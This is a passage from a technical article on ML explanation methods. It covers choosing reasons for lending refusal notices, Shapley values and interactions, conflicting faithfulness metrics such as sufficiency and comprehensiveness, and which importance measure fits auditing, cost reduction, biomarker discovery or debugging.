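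The regulation doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official interpretation doesn't require any one method for choosing the reasons, though it gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

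The order of the reasons can change depending on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose each late payment adds 1 to the log-odds of default, and each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) adds 0.05. The applicant has three late payments and 80% utilisation. Compared with an excellent customer with no late payments and 10% utilisation, utilisation contributes 3.5 and late payments contribute 3. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with one late payment and 50% utilisation, late payments contribute 2 and utilisation contributes 1.5.

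Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with a reference close to the approval threshold, because this shows applicants what they would have needed to qualify. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between an applicant and a reference applicant among the features. The procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the published illustration uses a much more favourable one, the 75th percentile of each feature.

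Interactions are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice limited to two reasons therefore depends on how the lender chooses them:

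| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect when corrected alone | Short history, high utilisation | 4 |
| Largest Shapley values | Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest comprehensiveness | Missed payments, and either short history or high utilisation | 7 |

Correcting either the short history or the high utilisation removes the full penalty of 4, so the notice needs to name only one of them. The Shapley rule omits both, even though correcting either would help more than correcting any other single factor. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail, because it leaves out problems when each is enough on its own to cause the same penalty.

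Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and the purposes of the notice support a reference near the threshold but do not settle how to treat interactions. They leave two of their three choices for future work: how to judge each result and how to combine the results. In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which the guidance on helpful notices allows, but the problem would remain for an applicant with ten factors.

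### Faithfulness metrics as referees

If a sparse ranking and a perturbation ranking differ, reporting the one that scores higher on a faithfulness metric works only if the metric tests the claim the explanation is meant to support, because faithfulness metrics also give conflicting results.

In ERASER, an early example, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each text by LIME, by gradients, and by attention, which is the weight the network gives each word when combining them. They averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The same method scored best on both criteria in all seven datasets, LIME in six and gradients in one. But in five of the seven, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness and lost to it on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps there were only 0.009 to 0.015, so some of these reversals may be noise.

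LIME may do well partly because of how it is tested. It fits its weights to the model's outputs on texts with words removed, and the two criteria also remove words. A ranking should do well when the metric alters the input in the same way as the ranking method, even if another alteration would be more realistic.

An explanation can match human judgment and still miss words that the model uses, so agreement with people cannot replace these metrics. Attention matched the passages that people had marked better than the other two methods did on five of the seven datasets, but it was the least comprehensive of the three on all seven.

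Later studies reach similar conclusions. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues compared metrics for local explanations of classifiers on tabular data and found that the metrics disagree, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite two even more pessimistic studies from 2025. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover judged some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects.

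Shanklin and colleagues also prove that disagreement can occur even when every metric is calculated perfectly. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of importance scores, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the top two features of each.

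| Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different row scores best on each metric. The scores in the top row exactly match the effects of removing features one at a time, but their top two features do worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness because the model contains strong interactions. A perturbation ranking can therefore be accurate about single features and still be a poor way to choose a short list of features. The model was built to produce this conflict, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

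A good faithfulness score is not evidence that the model's predictions are correct. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets. They used two faithfulness metrics, one that compares importance scores with changes in the prediction and one that removes features in order of importance. They also measured the explanations' stability and complexity. They report that explanation quality did not always track the model's accuracy, and that the dataset's complexity and feature distribution seemed to matter more.

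A metric can still be a useful referee if the analyst takes a few precautions:

- **Choose the metric from the claim, before computing any scores.** Comprehensiveness is a fair test of "the refusal depends on these features" and an unfair one of "these features are enough".
- **Include random lists of the same length.** On one ERASER dataset, attention had an average comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random word orders had 0.034, so attention was hardly better than chance.
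- **Include an empty list when testing sufficiency.** If a model predicts refusal with a probability of 0.90 when every feature has its replacement value, and 0.95 for the real applicant, then even a list with no features has a sufficiency score of only 0.05.
- **Try a second replacement value.** If the winner changes, the metric is comparing replacement values as much as explanations.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

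| Purpose | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Auditing a deployed model | Change in the fixed model's output, for single features and groups |
| Dropping a costly measurement | Refit importance of everything that the measurement supplies |
| Finding all relevant biomarkers | Conditional SAGE or disentangled importance |
| Debugging | Permutation importance on training and held-out rows, then local explanations of errors |
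| Telling a person why a lender refused them | A short local list from the fixed model, tested for sufficiency and comprehensiveness |

**Auditing a deployed model.** An auditor wants to know how a particular model behaves, so the measure should perturb that model. Measuring changes in the model's output instead of its loss also counts features that the model uses badly. A sparse surrogate can suggest which features to check, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because the surrogate's limit on the number of features could have produced it. If the model doesn't take race as an input, perturbing race won't show whether it discriminates by race through other features. The auditor can instead compare the model's predictions across racial groups, then perturb the likely proxies together.

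If a hospital stops using a blood test to save money, it can retrain its model on the remaining features, so refit importance directly measures how losing the test affects the model's performance. One test may supply several columns, and the analyst should remove them all at once. If the hospital may drop two tests, it needs to retrain the model without either, because each may compensate for the other when only one is removed. An ordinary sparse method is a poor guide here because it ignores cost. If an expensive scan and a cheap questionnaire carry the same information, the lasso may keep the scan.

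**Finding all relevant biomarkers.** A researcher who wants to find every marker related to a disease needs a measure that assigns importance to redundant features. Conditional SAGE and disentangled importance both do this, while a lasso or refit importance can miss an entire group of interchangeable markers. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that an elastic net is an alternative for a first screen that takes little compute. All of these methods can assign importance to a marker that is merely correlated with one that matters, so researchers need laboratory work to tell the two apart. False positives lead to some extra experiments, but a marker that the screen misses may never get tested.

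**Debugging.** A developer wants to know what the model does wrong, so the most interesting features are those it uses without benefit. In Molnar and colleagues' example with random noise, a permutation test on held-out rows alone would not have revealed that the model used the noise. A high score on training rows and a score near zero on held-out rows for the same feature is a sign of overfitting. For a mistake on a particular input, a sparse local explanation is a good start because it is quick to read and can suggest a hypothesis, which the developer should then test by changing the suspicious feature and rerunning the model.

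When a lender refuses an applicant, the explanation should describe the model that made the decision, compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, and combine related features into a list of reasons the applicant can understand. Before sending it, the lender can check whether correcting everything on the list would change the prediction to an approval. If it would not, the list is missing something the applicant needs to know. Sufficiency matters too, but a list chosen for sufficiency alone could lead the applicant to fix problems that make no difference to the decision.

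### What to report when the rankings differ

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of attributing a prediction to features relies on assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the reference input and the distribution of the perturbations. They say that a ranking is meaningful only relative to these choices, so authors should publish them with the ranking. They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies of local explanations.

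Anyone comparing a sparse ranking with a perturbation ranking also has to describe the short list and what it leaves out. The table shows what to report, using the three-feature example, in which the target is X1 + X2 + 0.6·X3 plus noise with variance 1. The values hold when there is plenty of data.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Which two features predict the target best, and what does the full model rely on? |
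| The measures | Best-subset selection, and permutation importance under squared loss for the full linear model, on held-out rows |
| K or the penalty | K = 2, set in advance |
| Accuracy retained by the short list | R² of 0.77 with X1 and X3, compared with 0.81 for all three features |
| Importance of what was left out | Retraining without X2 raises the loss by 0.19. Its permutation score in the full model is 2, the same as X1's. |
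| Groups and ties | X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9 and are interchangeable. Shuffled together, they score 7.6, compared with 0.72 for X3. |
| Uncertainty | On new datasets, the best pair contains X1 about half the time and X2 the other half. |

Two of these items are easy to get wrong. For a surrogate, the accuracy retained means how closely the short list reproduces the original model's predictions, not how well it predicts the target. To measure the importance of the omitted features, the analyst should remove them all together, because removing a hundred features with negligible individual scores can greatly reduce accuracy.

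The entry for K should also include who chose it and how. A reader will interpret a list of ten features differently if ten was the software's default rather than the point at which accuracy stopped improving.

A one-sentence explanation should include both the tie and the omission. In this example, the analyst could write, "X3 and either X1 or X2 predict the target almost as well as all three features, but the full model uses all three." A reader who saw only the list "X1, X3" would probably conclude that X2 didn't matter.
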